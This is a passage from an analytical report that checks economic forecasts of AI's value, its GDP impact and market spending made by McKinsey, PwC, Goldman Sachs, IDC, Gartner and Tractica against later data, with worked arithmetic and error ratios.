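The third comparison sets the $3.9 trillion for 2022 against Gartner's November 2021 forecast of $62.5 billion in AI software revenue for the same year, a ratio of about 63. This overstates the return on AI because software revenue leaves out the AI that companies build themselves and what they pay for chips, cloud computing and consultants. But even if their full spending on AI were five times the software bill, each dollar would still have to return almost $13. Buyers who earn that much usually rush to buy more, but Gartner expected software revenue to grow by only 21%. The ratio makes the forecast doubtful but doesn't refute it, because the best uses may come first and the next dollar might earn far less than the average one.

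To settle the 2018 forecast, someone would have to measure the same three things for 2022: lower costs, new revenue and better customer experience, each compared with what companies would have achieved without AI. Gartner's 2021 press release offers indirect evidence against the forecast gain of $3.9 trillion. The firm had found that organisations often experimented with AI but struggled to make it part of their standard operations. It predicted that it would take until 2025 for half of them to reach or pass what it called the "stabilization stage" of using AI. It also said that difficulty getting business value from AI could hold back software sales.

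The forecast for 2022 was probably too high, but this evidence can't show by how much. The 2019 claim deserves less trust because it also conflicts with Gartner's own earlier forecast.

### Adding up use cases

McKinsey used a different method in 2023 to estimate generative AI's value at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. It added up the value of 63 "use cases", specific jobs that companies could give the technology, such as drafting software code or writing marketing copy. The advantage over multiplying wages is that companies can try each use. For example, a manager who doubts the figure for customer service can run a pilot.

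The weak point of this method is adding up the savings from separate use cases, because they overlap. Suppose a phone company spends $100 million a year on customer service. A chatbot that handles half of the calls would save $50 million on its own, and a tool that helps staff deal with calls 30% more cheaply would save $30 million on its own. Together they save $65 million, not $80 million, because the chatbot leaves only half of the calls for the staff. An analyst has to correct for every such overlap, and with 63 use cases there are many. The total also leaves out uses that don't exist yet, which makes it too low.

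The total also depends on what the analyst counts as AI. McKinsey (2023) reported a much lower potential for generative AI in manufacturing and supply chains than its earlier work had reported for AI. Most of the value there had come from numerical and optimisation work, such as predicting demand or planning routes, and generative AI does little of that work. Most of the new potential came from a few business functions. *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year*, a Fast Company article by McKinsey researchers, presented generative AI as adding 15% to 40% to the value of earlier kinds of AI. This implies that McKinsey valued those earlier kinds at roughly $11 trillion to $17 trillion a year.

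That article also described the sum as "equivalent to" $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion in global corporate profits, so newspapers had some basis for later reporting it as profits. Yee and colleagues, who were also McKinsey partners, presented the estimate as an addition to the world economy by 2040. Axios' *Where AI's productivity revolution will strike first* (2023) describes the range as greater than Germany's GDP, but only the top of the range exceeded that GDP, which was about $4 trillion.

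It is too early to score a figure for 2040, and surveys of what companies have gained so far offer limited help. The Belfer Center points out that the surveys by Deloitte, McKinsey and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked about all kinds of AI. When BCG separated the types, most of the applications that companies mentioned used predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies rather than generates. The savings in these surveys may therefore come largely from this older technology, which McKinsey had valued separately. McKinsey itself said in 2026 that "sustained impact on performance is elusive," as quoted in The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*.

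### McKinsey's AI value curve

McKinsey returned to the question in an article that McKinsey titled *The AI value curve: The economics of applying AI to existing work*. It came out on 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026). This time the firm started from wages again, as in 2013, but subtracted what the AI costs:

gain per hour = labour cost − cost of running the AI − cost of human review and rework

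McKinsey calculated this for tasks in 831 occupations, by region and industry. It multiplied the gain by the number of hours that AI could take over, and counted only the tasks for which AI is cheaper than a person. The total is $2.52 trillion a year. ZDNet Korea's *AI에 일 맡기면…CEO는 시간당 20달러 아끼고 웨이터는 손해* (2026) read these approximate world averages off McKinsey's charts:

| Occupation | Gain for each hour of work given to AI |
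|---|---|
| Chief executive | $20 |
| Lawyer | $15 |
| Nurse | $12 |
| Software developer | $6 |
| Teacher | $3 |
| Customer service agent | $1.50 |
| Waiter | −$2 |

McKinsey assumed that AI costs the same everywhere, so the gain is larger where workers cost more. For an hour of a software developer's work, the gain is about $33 in the United States and $6 on average worldwide. The firm expects AI to help chief executives with tasks such as preparing for meetings and summarising briefing papers, but not to replace the executives.

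Some results need more explanation. Education ranks second among industries, at $410 billion a year, with an average gain of about $9 an hour. Teachers gain only about $3 an hour, so workers in other education jobs must gain much more.

The review cost comes from people checking the AI's work, and McKinsey's article includes a rule from David Tepper, the chief executive of Ascerta, for when using AI is still worthwhile. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and its result takes ten minutes to check. If the AI succeeds with probability p, it saves an average of 60 × p minutes of manual work, while checking always takes 10. Using AI saves time overall if p is above 10 ÷ 60, or only about 17%. This threshold rises once the company has to pay for the AI, and the rule assumes that the check catches every mistake.

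When McKinsey recalculated the total with AI costs 30% higher, it fell by $850 billion to $1.67 trillion. IANS's *AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026) reports that the US figure fell from $960 billion to $640 billion. The estimates before and after the change can fairly be compared because they come from the same model. McKinsey wasn't predicting that costs would rise, though ZDNet Korea notes that AI prices have recently moved by more than 30%. ITPro reported that about a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said operating costs had already constrained their use of AI.

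The drop also implies a rough minimum for the value of the labour that AI replaces in the model. If C is the yearly cost of the AI and its supervision, raising C by 30% can reduce the total by at most 0.3 × C, since any task that becomes unprofitable drops out. The total fell by $0.85 trillion, so C must be at least $2.8 trillion. Adding the $2.52 trillion that remains after costs gives a labour value of at least $5.3 trillion a year. Companies would therefore spend at least 53 cents on AI and supervision for every dollar of labour replaced. By the same reasoning, if costs fell by 30%, the total would rise to at least $3.4 trillion.

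The value curve's $2.52 trillion and McKinsey's 2023 estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion measure different things, so the lower number isn't necessarily a cut. The 2023 figure adds up gains from 63 selected business uses, while the 2026 figure covers tasks across occupations and subtracts the cost of the AI and of human review. A closer match from 2023 is generative AI's value across all the work it could assist. Subtracting the $11 trillion to $17 trillion for earlier AI from McKinsey's total for all AI, $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion, puts that value at roughly $6 trillion to $8 trillion. Before costs, the 2026 model gives $5.3 trillion or more, so the two estimates may not disagree.

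The gap between McKinsey's two estimates for the United States narrows in the same way. The scenario for 2030 was $2.9 trillion a year. The value curve gives $960 billion after costs, but at least $2 trillion before them. Robots and four more years of progress could plausibly account for the rest.

The value curve has no target date, so it can never be scored as a forecast for a particular year. McKinsey offers it as a guide to where companies should look first, not as a prediction of GDP. It leaves out one-off spending on infrastructure, training and reorganisation, which would reduce the gain, and limits such as employment law. Its parts are easier to check than its total. For example, a US company that gives coding work to AI can record its AI bill and the hours its developers spend on review, then check whether it makes a net gain of $33 for each hour of work handed over.

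The model also helps answer whether AI could have saved as much as McKinsey estimated in 2013. McKinsey's range was about $7.2 trillion to $9.3 trillion a year in 2025 dollars. The $5.3 trillion is a minimum for AI in 2026, so the 2013 estimate may have been roughly right before costs, or somewhat too high. After costs it was much too high, especially for office workers. McKinsey valued an hour of their time at around $17.50 in 2013, assuming a 2,000-hour year. By its 2026 figures, an employer who gives AI an hour of a customer service agent's work saves about $1.50 after costs, although that is a world average that includes countries with much lower wages.

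## Scoring forecasts of AI's effect on GDP

Checking a forecast of AI's effect on GDP requires working out AI's part in the GDP figures that governments publish every quarter. PwC's 2017 forecast and the McKinsey Global Institute's 2018 forecast have four years left to run. Of the two forecasts Goldman Sachs published in 2023, only one has calendar dates, and it shows no effect before 2027. It is too early to give any of these forecasts a final score, but it is possible to check whether they are on course.

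### How PwC reached 14%

PwC forecast that AI could raise global GDP in 2030 by up to 14%, or $15.7 trillion. It calculated this with a computable general equilibrium model, a type of simulation that governments and the World Bank use to study policies such as tariffs and carbon taxes.

1. Economists start with a table of who buys what from whom. PwC used a trade database covering 140 countries and 57 industries, which it merged into seven regions and seven sectors.
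2. They write rules for how people and firms behave. Households try to be as well off as possible, firms maximise profit, and prices adjust until buyers take everything that firms produce.
3. They run the model forward without any new AI. This gave PwC its baseline of $114 trillion in 2030.
4. They change a few numbers to represent AI and run the model again. PwC changed output per hour, the variety of goods, the quality of goods and the time people have available.
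5. They subtract the first run from the second. The difference is AI's effect.

Such a model has the advantage of including knock-on effects. If AI brings builders more orders, they buy more materials and compete with other industries for workers. But the result depends mostly on the numbers entered in step 4, and running the model doesn't show whether those numbers are right.

To forecast AI's effect on output per hour, PwC estimated from past data how much productivity rose with each unit of AI, then multiplied this by the amount of AI it expected firms to install by 2030. It used its best estimate for each industry even when that estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it replaced negative estimates with zero, arguing that negative effects made no sense and were probably noise. That argument is reasonable, but PwC kept the noise that was positive, which biases the result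 upwards. For example, suppose AI has no effect in ten industries, and random noise produces estimates of +2% in five and −2% in the other five. The average is correctly zero, but replacing the negative estimates with zero raises it to 1%.

PwC also lacked data on how many jobs firms in China could automate, so it used South Korea's. China's forecast gain of 26.1%, or $7.0 trillion, is almost half the world total. For Latin America, PwC used data from Chile, which produces 5% of the region's GDP. But it assumed no AI adoption in India and other countries it had no data for, which makes the total too low.

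PwC based its inputs for better products on expert scores. With the German research organisation Fraunhofer, it listed nearly 300 uses of AI and rated each from 1 to 5 on several criteria. On quality, a 5 meant AI could be a matter of life and death, as with a car that avoids accidents, and a 1 meant customers would hardly notice. PwC then had to convert these scores into percentages.

For personalised products, PwC relied on a Deloitte survey about goods such as clothes, holidays and soft drinks, and found that customers would pay 25% more on average. It applied the full increase to a score of 5, no increase to a score of 1, and a curve that rises slowly at first to the scores in between. The simplest such curve, 25% × ((score − 1) ÷ 4)², gives about 6% for a score of 3. PwC found no suitable research on quality, so it asked its own UK economists for the lowest effect they could reasonably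 attach to each score.

GDP doesn't count willingness to pay, so most of the $9.1 trillion that PwC attributed to consumption gets into GDP indirectly. Better products raise profits, which attract new firms, and competition then lowers prices so people can afford to buy more. This only works if new firms can enter the market, and PwC warned that companies with exclusive control of data might keep them out.

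PwC ran three alternative scenarios. The lowest, at $11.2 trillion or 9.8% of GDP, assumed that the world would take until 2040 to adopt as much AI as the main scenario had by 2030. None of the three tested what would happen if AI raised productivity by less than PwC had estimated, so the figure PwC called the minimum across its scenarios is not a floor for AI's effect on GDP.

### PwC's "economic prize" and world GDP so far

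PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* describes its results as the potential "size of the economic prize", not as direct estimates of future growth, because wars, financial crises and other shocks will also affect GDP and because PwC's baseline uses average past growth, which already includes the effects of earlier technologies. If those effects are fading, AI could contribute everything PwC expected and world GDP might still only match the baseline. In its technical report, PwC assumed that new AI would raise growth above its past average, but acknowledged that it couldn't say how much of the gain would come on top of past trends.

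World GDP at market exchange rates has grown by roughly 2.7% a year since 2016, according to World Bank data. At that rate, it rose from $75 trillion to about $95 trillion in 2025, in 2016 dollars. Assuming steady growth, PwC's baseline would have reached $98 trillion by then, and its forecast with AI would have reached $107 trillion. The world economy is therefore slightly below the level PwC expected without any new AI.

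This shortfall doesn't refute PwC's forecast, because the pandemic alone could explain it. But if AI had been adding to GDP at the steady pace needed to reach 14%, the world without AI would have produced only about $88 trillion in 2025, which implies growth of 1.8% a year, a rate few economists would believe. PwC expected adoption to start slowly, then speed up around 2021 or 2022. It modelled AI's effects as an average of a straight line and an S-shaped curve. By 2026 the straight line is 69% of the way to its 2030 value, and an S-curve centred on the middle of the period would be further along. Under this model, most of AI's direct effect should already have arrived in the regions that adopt fastest, such as North America.

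### McKinsey's S-curve

The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that AI would add about $13 trillion to output by 2030, or 1.2% of additional growth a year. It simulated how companies would adopt five types of AI, with about 70% using at least one by 2030. In the simulation, adoption follows an S-curve. Few companies start early, because learning to use the technology is expensive. Competition then pushes others to follow, and adoption slows once most companies that want AI have it.

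A common formula for such a curve is

share of companies at time t = A ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where A is the share that eventually adopts, m is the year in which half of that share has adopted, and k sets how steep the curve is. The formula shows why such forecasts are hard to refute early. With k at 0.5, a curve heading for 70% of companies looks almost the same in its first years as one heading for 35% with a midpoint 1.4 years sooner. A slow start therefore fits both a large effect and a small one.

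McKinsey gave a rough timetable, writing that AI's contribution to growth could be at least three times higher by 2030 than over the first five years. If the contribution was constant from 2018 to 2023 and then rises in a straight line to three times the early rate in 2030, AI would have to add about 0.7 percentage points a year at first and 2.2 points in 2030 to average 1.2 points over the twelve years. On that path, AI would have raised world GDP by 3.6% by 2023 and 5.7% by 2025. If the final rate is five times the early one, the figures are 2.6% and 4.5%.

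Almost nobody thinks AI added 3.6%, or even 2.6%, to world GDP by 2023. ChatGPT was only a year old, so the gain would have had to come mostly from older kinds of AI. In 2024 Joseph Briggs, who wrote Goldman Sachs's AI forecasts with Devesh Kodnani, said the firm hadn't yet seen much impact on productivity growth. The early part of McKinsey's path was probably several times too high, and whether the later part makes up for it depends on the next four years.

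### Why Goldman Sachs has two such different figures

In March 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. That autumn it added a far smaller boost from AI to its long-term growth forecasts. Christopher Anstey reported for Bloomberg that Goldman expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. The boost for the euro area would start at 0.1 points in 2028 and reach 0.3 by 2034. Japan would get 0.3 points by 2033 and China 0.2 by 2034.

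If the US boost grows steadily from 0.1 to 0.4 points, it adds up to 2.0% of GDP by 2034. The other regions get less, so the gain for the world must be below 2%, compared with the 7% forecast in March. For the United States, Goldman's estimate of 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year would make output per hour 16% higher after ten years, eight times the 2.0%. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is about 1% over ten years, half the 2.0%.

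The larger figures start from estimates of how many work tasks AI could automate. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could eventually automate around 25% of tasks in advanced economies and 10% to 20% in emerging ones. It converted this into labour savings and time for other work, assuming that AI spreads widely over a decade. It concluded that world GDP could be as much as 15% higher in the long run, provided displaced workers find new jobs and companies can raise the capital they need. The 15% figure is an estimate of potential and has no start date.

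To put dates on its forecast, Goldman had to assume when companies would adopt AI. It expected widespread adoption to pick up only in the second half of the 2020s in the United States, and later elsewhere. It expected adoption to still be incomplete by 2034.

Goldman also lowered the figure to avoid double counting. Its growth forecasts already allowed for new technology, and investment in computers and communications had been the main source of productivity growth in major economies for two or three decades. A company that buys AI may be spending money it would otherwise have spent on other software. Productivity growth also tends to slow as countries become richer, so part of AI's boost only offsets that slowdown.

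Suppose productivity would grow 1.5% a year on past trends and AI contributes 1.5 points. If AI displaces other technology that would have contributed 0.6 points, and the rest of the trend fades by 0.3 points, growth is 2.1%. AI contributed 1.5 points, but a forecaster should raise the growth forecast by only 0.6 points.

PwC described the same problem in its caveats but did not adjust its headline figure for it. Goldman's March figure is better suited to a headline, but its autumn numbers are better forecasts because they account for the problem.

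So far, only Goldman's prediction that AI would add nothing measurable before 2027 can be checked in its dated forecast. The 0.1-point effect it expects in 2027 may never be checkable, because statisticians often revise their estimates of productivity growth by more than that. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average annual productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%.

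### What US productivity figures show

US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Two quarters earlier the rate was 0.3%, revised down from a first estimate of 0.8% (Quartz, 2026). An annual rate scales one quarter's growth up to a full year, which makes small changes look large. People can therefore pick a quarter to support the claim that AI is transforming the economy or the claim that it is doing nothing.

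Longer periods are more informative. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and 2.1% in 2025 as a whole, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*. Productivity growth hardly changed between those two periods, although AI improved a great deal.

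U.S. productivity growth accelerated earlier. Batten calculated in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that productivity grew 2.7% a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* gives average growth of 1.0% a year for 2010 to 2019 and 1.9% for 2020 to 2025.

If AI caused all the growth in US output per hour above 1.0% a year since the start of 2023, it has made output per hour nearly 6% higher. PwC expected productivity gains from AI to raise North American GDP by 6.7% by 2030, and a straight line to that figure passes through about 5% in late 2026. On that assumption, one could argue that the United States is on PwC's path, at least for the productivity half of the forecast.

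That gives AI far too much credit. Morningstar points out that productivity growth picked up well before most companies used AI, and suggests that a worker shortage led firms to invest in other labour-saving equipment. The result also depends heavily on the comparison used. The latest year's growth is only 0.2 percentage points above the 2020 to 2025 average, which leaves little increase to attribute to AI.

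Asking companies directly avoids the need for a baseline, but it depends on managers knowing the answer. Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Europe and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but about 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity. If the remaining 20% produced a fifth of all output and each became 5% more productive, AI would have raised total productivity by 1%, or by 2% if each gained 10%. Both figures are guesses at the scale of the effect, and probably high for the world as a whole.

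### Building data centres and using AI

Much of the argument about AI and US growth in 2025 was about spending on construction and equipment rather than productivity. Companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Investment counts towards GDP, so many commentators concluded that AI was holding up the economy. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, cited by Gizmodo, calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of the year. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment accounted for 39% of growth in the third quarter.

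Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, said instead that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, mainly because of imports. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up consumption, investment, government spending and exports and subtracting imports, because GDP covers only what a country produces itself. Suppose a company building a data centre spends $60 million on servers from Taiwan and $40 million on American builders and electrical equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so US GDP rises by $40 million. Furman's 92% covers all such equipment and software, whether or not it is for AI, and doesn't subtract imports.

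Morningstar accepts the point about imports but argues that the true contribution was 0.4 percentage points, about a fifth of US growth that year. In its view, the estimate of zero leaves out buildings and equipment other than computers (the $40 million in the example), as well as companies' spending on AI services, which the national accounts treat as investment in an intangible asset. Morningstar also thinks the official figures miss some computer equipment, and that including it would raise the contribution to 0.6 points.

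Morningstar's accounting argument looks stronger, since a data centre needs more than imported chips. But AI spending's contribution to GDP may still have been smaller than 0.4 points once the rest of the economy adjusted. Morningstar notes that if the central bank keeps interest rates higher to offset the extra demand, AI spending crowds out other spending and mainly affects interest rates.

Morningstar and Goldman both see little effect of AI on productivity so far. "Basically zero" referred to investment net of imports, so it doesn't show that AI is useless. Morningstar's 0.4 points isn't evidence that PwC or McKinsey was right either, because they expected most of the gains to come from companies using AI to produce more and sell better products.

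The argument about imports doesn't apply to forecasts of world GDP, because one country's imports are another's exports. But the spending is still too small to make the 2030 forecasts correct. The $800 billion that Morgan Stanley expects in 2026 is about 0.7% of world output. Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If spending doubles from $400 billion to $800 billion and then stays there, it adds $400 billion to growth in the first year and nothing in the second.

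### The growth needed by 2030

PwC's and McKinsey's figures can still come true if AI adds enough growth from 2027 to 2030. The amount depends on how much AI has already added by the end of 2026. If G is the total gain forecast for 2030 and x is the gain so far, the extra growth needed in each of the four years is

((1 + G) ÷ (1 + x))^(1/4) − 1

The table uses 13.8% for PwC's main figure ($15.7 trillion ÷ $114 trillion), 9.8% for its slow-adoption scenario and 15.4% for McKinsey's 1.2% a year.

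| AI's gain in world GDP by the end of 2026 | PwC, main figure | PwC, slow adoption | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 points a year | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 2% | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

If AI has added 1% to world GDP so far, it must add about 3 percentage points a year to growth for PwC's main forecast to come true. World growth would have to double to roughly 6% a year and stay there for four years. The world economy grew by about 6% in 2021, but that was a one-year rebound from the pandemic. For even PwC's slow scenario to come true, AI would now have to add more than 2 points a year.

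The bottom row makes the optimistic assumption that AI has already raised world GDP by nearly as much as it would have raised US GDP if it had caused the entire acceleration since 2023. Even then, AI would have to contribute more each year than Goldman expects in any year up to 2034. Goldman's forecast for specific years implies that AI will have raised US GDP by only about 0.7% by 2030, compared with PwC's 14.5% for North America.

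PwC's 14% is very likely much too high if it is read as a forecast for 2030. If AI adds 3% to world GDP by then, the error ratio will be 4.6. McKinsey's estimate has a similar ratio, around 5. Goldman's 7% has no deadline to score it against, but if its period is counted from 2023, AI would have to add much more than the firm's own growth forecasts allow.

### The case that the gains are late

Goldman argues that the delay is normal. Productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer came more than a decade after the inventions, and appeared in national statistics only once about half of the businesses that could benefit had adopted the technology. ChatGPT is four years old. If generative AI follows the same pattern, its effects should become visible in the early 2030s, and the lack of a clear effect in 2026 is weak evidence of how large they will eventually be.

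There is also direct evidence that AI can raise productivity where people use it. In the studies Goldman had reviewed by 2024, workers' productivity rose by about 25% on average after they adopted AI. Only about 5% of US companies used generative AI in regular production at the time, so even large gains at those companies could easily go unnoticed in national GDP. However, researchers tend to study tasks that suit AI, and a worker who writes emails 25% faster doesn't become 25% more productive overall.

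If, as the survey of executives suggests, 70% of firms already use AI and most of them see no effect, then either adoption has passed the threshold of one half without result, or the threshold refers to deeper use than just having the software. Goldman's condition was that AI becomes part of everyday work, and a firm can count as a user long before that happens.

The best reason to expect larger gains than Goldman forecast is that AI has improved so much since the forecast. In 2023 Briggs and Kodnani called the more extreme predictions "very premature" because of the limits of models at the time. They expected AI mainly to take over easier, time-consuming tasks. The models of late 2026 can do much harder work, so the final gains could be larger, and companies have more reason to adopt AI quickly.

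PwC's main figure for 2030 would come true in about 2039 if AI added nothing to world growth before 2027 and a full percentage point every year from then on. If AI's boost to US growth follows Goldman's path and then stays at 0.4 points a year, the United States won't reach the 14.5% that PwC forecast for North America until the early 2060s.

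## Scoring forecasts of AI spending and revenue

Forecasts of AI spending and revenue are easier to check than forecasts of AI's value or its effect on GDP, because companies record what they buy and sell in their accounts. Checking these forecasts doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Listed companies publish accounts every quarter, so the outcome is usually available within months.

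Few companies report AI spending or revenue separately. Amazon's reported spending on buildings and equipment covers warehouses as well as data centres. A software vendor reports what customers paid for a program, not how much of the price was for its AI features. Research firms therefore have to decide what counts as AI, and their definitions differ from firm to firm and change over time.

### What counts as the AI market

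In August 2020, IDC released two figures for the size of the AI market that year. IDC gave $156.5 billion in its AI Tracker, which follows vendors' sales. It gave $50.1 billion in its Spending Guide, which breaks purchases down by industry and use, according to IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Is Expected to Double in Four Years*.

IDC (2022) later explained the gap. The Tracker includes programs that would still work without their AI, such as accounting software that flags unusual invoices, while the Spending Guide includes an application only if AI is essential to it. Applications that depend on AI made up just 12.9% of the Tracker's AI software market in 2021.

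IDC then widened the Tracker to cover more types of software. Its later releases give sales for 2021 and growth over 2020, so we can calculate IDC's new estimate of the 2020 market.

| IDC publication | AI market in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Spending Guide, August 2020 | $50 billion |
| Tracker, August 2020 | $157 billion |
| Tracker, February 2021 | $281 billion |
| Tracker, later in 2021 | $297 billion |
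| Tracker, September 2022 | $318 billion |

The newsletter article *AI Sales Closing In on $500 Billion* compared a new figure with an old one and reported that AI revenue would rise from $156.5 billion in 2020 to $341.8 billion in 2021. That is growth of 118%, whereas IDC had forecast 15.2%.

Gartner's totals are broader still. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that the world would spend $644 billion on generative AI that year, but 62% of this was for devices such as phones and PCs. Six months later, Gartner (2025) put spending on AI-capable phones and PCs at $389 billion. Gartner (2026) gives $792 billion for spending on all devices in 2025, so about half of the world's device spending counted as AI spending. Gartner must be including close to the full price of each phone, even when the buyer only wanted to replace a broken one.

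A change in what a forecast counts can also look like a change in the forecaster's expectations. In September 2025 Gartner forecast $2.02 trillion of AI spending for 2026, and in January Gartner (2026) raised this to $2.53 trillion. CIO Dive reported that Gartner had added roughly $500 billion to its forecast. But Gartner had also rearranged its categories and raised its figure for 2025 from $1.48 trillion to $1.76 trillion. Applying its old growth rate of 37% to the new 2025 figure would have given $2.40 trillion for 2026. About three quarters of the increase therefore came from the higher figure for 2025, and the rest from faster expected growth. Some of the 2025 revision may reflect real growth, since AI spending was rising quickly late that year, but the published tables don't show how much came from the new categories.

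### Counting the same money twice

Suppose a chipmaker sells $30 million of chips to a server manufacturer, which sells the servers to a cloud company for $40 million. The cloud company rents them to an AI developer for $50 million over their lifetime, and the developer sells $60 million of subscriptions. Adding up everyone's sales gives an AI market of $180 million, although the final customers paid only $60 million.

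Gartner's September 2025 table lists AI chips ($209 billion in 2025), AI servers ($268 billion) and rented AI servers ($18 billion) separately and includes all three in its total. Nothing in the press release indicates that Gartner subtracts the chips from the price of the machines that contain them. If it doesn't, and all the chips end up in servers, phones and PCs also counted in the table, the total is about 16% too high.

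Double counting distorts growth rates less than it distorts totals. A total that includes each chip twice every year will still rise at about the right rate, but it doesn't measure what customers pay for AI.

Capital spending raises similar problems, even though the figures come straight from company accounts. In August 2026, analysts expected the large US cloud companies to spend $794 billion during the year. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adjusts this figure to estimate AI investment. It subtracts what the cloud companies spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all of the increase since then went to AI, and adds investment by private companies and companies outside the United States. Where possible, it also removes leased equipment that another company has already reported as its own purchase. The result is about $1 trillion worldwide,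 including $581 billion in the United States. The $794 billion figure is therefore about $200 billion below this estimate of worldwide AI investment and about $200 billion above the US estimate.

### Forecasts from before 2023

IDC's *Worldwide Cognitive Systems and Artificial Intelligence Revenues Forecast to Surge*, from 2016, has the best result among the older forecasts. IDC expected AI revenue to grow from almost $8 billion that year to more than $47 billion in 2020. The forecast came from IDC's Spending Guide, so the comparable outcome is the Guide's 2020 figure of $50.1 billion, which gives an error ratio of 0.94. The Tracker's first figure would give a ratio of 0.30, and its last figure would give 0.15.

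IDC was less accurate about what companies would buy. It expected them to spend $18.2 billion on AI applications in 2020, but they spent only $14.1 billion. Spending in other categories made up the difference. The outcome is also an estimate, which IDC itself made in the middle of a pandemic year.

IDC's next forecasts were much too low. In August 2020 it expected AI spending to reach $110 billion in 2024. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) implies about $228 billion for 2024. Zhitong Finance's *IDC* (2025) reports that IDC later estimated 2024 spending at $315.9 billion. The error ratio is 0.48 against the first estimate and 0.35 against the second. IDC's definition seems to have stayed roughly the same, since it still required AI to be central to an application, although the market now included generative AI.

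IDC's *Investment in Artificial Intelligence Solutions Will Accelerate* (2021) forecast AI spending of $204 billion in 2025. IDC's *Agentic AI to Dominate IT Budget Expansion Over Next Five Years* (2025) projected growth of 31.9% a year from 2025 to 2029. Applying that rate to the $315.9 billion for 2024 gives about $417 billion for 2025, roughly twice the 2021 forecast.

Mixing definitions can also make a missed forecast look accurate. The Tracker's 2020 forecast of more than $300 billion in 2024 closely matches the Spending Guide's $316 billion only by coincidence, because the market the Tracker covered was three times the size of the Guide's when IDC made the forecast.

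The research firm Tractica published a series of forecasts of 2025 AI software revenue. The May 2017 forecast, *Artificial Intelligence Software Revenue to Reach $59.8 Billion Worldwide by 2025*, raised a projection from 2016.

| Published | Revenue in the starting year | Forecast for 2025 | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractica, May 2017 | $1.4 billion (2016) | $59.8 billion | 43 times |
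| Tractica, December 2017 | $3.2 billion (2016) | $89.8 billion | 28 times |
| Tractica, 2018 | $8.1 billion (2018) | $105.8 billion | 13 times |
| Tractica, 2019 | $9.5 billion (2018) | $118.6 billion | 12 times |
| Tractica, January 2020 | $10.1 billion (2018) | $126.0 billion | 12 times |

Tractica more than doubled its forecast in under three years. It described several of the increases as upgrades and gave reasons such as faster adoption. But it also raised its estimates for past years. Between May and December 2017, its figure for 2016 went from $1.4 billion to $3.2 billion. From 2018 to 2020, the forecast rose only because its starting point was higher, as expected growth fell slightly.

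Tractica then became part of the research firm Omdia, which lowered the forecast because of the pandemic. Omdia's *Global AI Software Market Set to Rise Sixfold*, from July 2020, forecasts a market of nearly $100 billion in 2025.

We can compare the forecasts with two rough outcomes for 2025. Gartner puts AI software at $283 billion. IDC (2023) put it at $64 billion in 2022 and expected growth of 31.4% a year, which comes to about $145 billion in 2025 without generative AI. Tractica's last forecast has an error ratio of 0.45 against Gartner's figure and 0.87 against the IDC-based figure. The size of the error is uncertain because neither firm uses Tractica's definition, but all six forecasts were below both outcomes, and Omdia's revision moved the forecast further from them.

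Gartner's 2021 forecast of $62.5 billion in AI software revenue for 2022 is harder to judge. Gartner's *4 AI Software Trends Shifting Buying Behavior* later put the 2022 market at $124 billion, about twice the forecast. However, Gartner had put revenue for 2021 at $51.5 billion, according to EngineerIT's *Gartner forecasts worldwide AI software market to reach $62 billion in 2022*. Revenue would have had to grow by 141% in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared too late in the year to explain much of that. It is much more likely that the later figure uses a wider definition of AI software. IDC's figure of $64 billion for 2022 is very close to Gartner's forecast, but IDC may have counted different products.

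Forrester's forecasts covered only AI software, while IDC's also included hardware and services. *Sizing The AI Software Market* forecast $37 billion for 2025, with growth flattening in 2024 as AI became part of all software. *AI Software Spend Will Double From 2021 To 2025, Reaching $64 Billion* raised the figure by 73%. No like-for-like outcome is available, but Forrester expected spending to double in four years, and IDC's wider market grew almost fivefold over the same period.

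### Forecasts since 2023

In 2023, Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach $200 billion globally by 2025* projected investment of nearly $200 billion worldwide and nearly $100 billion in the United States. Fox Business' *Global investment in AI could near $200 billion by 2025* reports lower figures from the same research, $158.4 billion worldwide and $81.7 billion in the United States. Inflation probably explains most of the difference. A Goldman Sachs chart uses 2021 dollars, and US prices rose about 19% between 2021 and 2025. Adjusting the lower figures for that increase gives $188 billion and $97 billion.

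According to the same chart, Goldman made the forecast by starting with Stanford University's figures for private investment in AI and extending them using its analysts' revenue forecasts for Nvidia and three cloud businesses. The resulting growth was about 20% a year.

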